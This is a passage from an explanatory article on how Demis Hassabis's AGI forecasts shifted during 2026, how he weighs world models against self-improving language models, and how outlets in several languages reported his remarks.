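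Hassabis's distinction helps explain how both could look at the same year and disagree. Checking is easiest in mathematics, so AI research probably won't follow it quite as fast as Patel expects, though AI research is much closer to mathematics than to medicine on this measure.

A story Hassabis told at Stanford supports Patel. In DeepMind's early days, its program for Atari games kept losing at Pong 21–0 for what felt to him like six months, and he wondered whether they had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then it won a point, then several, then whole games. He concluded that once something in AI works at all, there is usually a way to improve it. If that is right, there is probably a way to make models better at AI research, since they can already do some of it.

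Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also invested in self-improving AI. Nolan reports that it is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, the company Jeff Dean left Google to start.

### Did Hassabis change his mind?

Hassabis's forecasts certainly changed:

| When he gave it, in 2026 | Forecast | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| January | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 |
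| May | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The April forecast comes from 澎湃新闻's report and the May one from the Stanford conversation. The October one comes from an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) and Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, give the same two to three years as 澎湃新闻 does, so the figure is probably right. (The Chinese report still calls him chief executive, though, more than two months after he gave up the job.)

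How much his forecast changed depends on which of his January forecasts you start from. The middle of "five to ten years" was mid-2033, and the middle of the October range is spring 2029, about four years earlier. But in January he also stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, which is less than two years after spring 2029.

He changed the date but kept the same requirements. In May he said that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). He imagined AI that planned in pictures instead of text, as people sometimes do. He thought this was "almost certainly going to be needed", though he allowed that AI might find a way around it.

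In June, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Albergotti asked Hassabis whether Amodei's route to AGI would work, through text-based models like Anthropic's Mythos that might soon be able to improve themselves, or whether AGI needed a multimodal approach like Gemini's. Hassabis answered that DeepMind was pursuing several routes at once and pushing each as far as it could. He added that a complete AGI would also have to understand the physical world, an ability that robots and smart glasses clearly needed. Albergotti said he would take that as a "no".

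AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, went further in its summary, stating that a system can't reach AGI by improving itself through code and text alone. In the translated answer, Hassabis doesn't say that; he repeats what a finished AGI must be able to do and leaves open who or what will work out how to do it. In January, reporters had also turned a claim about what AGI must be able to do into a claim about how it can be reached.

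Hassabis had also admitted to underestimating language models. At Stanford he said the only scientific surprise of the previous 15 years had been how well transformers worked for language. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the real world or a simulated one. To explain it, he suggested that language may be more grounded in the world than linguists had thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers may pass on a little of their own experience with each judgement.

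Both explanations make it easier to believe that language models could learn still more about the world without acting in it. But a human rater's "yes" or "no" carries very little information, and it's hard to see how anyone could teach a robot to catch a falling glass with such answers.

Hassabis changed jobs in August. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages he and Pichai sent to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. He would still advise on models and research, but Kavukcuoglu would run both. Neither message mentioned world models, which may mean nothing, since the messages were about who would do which job. But the change means that someone else now decides how much of DeepMind's effort goes into world models.

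In the October interview, Hassabis still expected AGI to differ from existing models by thinking consistently and having original ideas, according to InternetUA. Others had set a lower standard. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that humanity had entered the age of AGI, 程 reports.

Hassabis revised the date but kept his argument, though the reasons he gave for the new date had more to do with Amodei's argument than with his own. When he told Axios in May that AGI might come by 2029, he pointed to agents that were starting to work. He told Albergotti that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He didn't say that world models had arrived sooner than he expected. 澎湃新闻 attributes the October revision partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, but doesn't quote him making that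 connection.

Two to three years is a short time to find the breakthroughs Hassabis thought were missing in January and build them into a finished system. He may think DeepMind's researchers have nearly found them, or he may now expect AI to do more of the searching than he expected at Davos.
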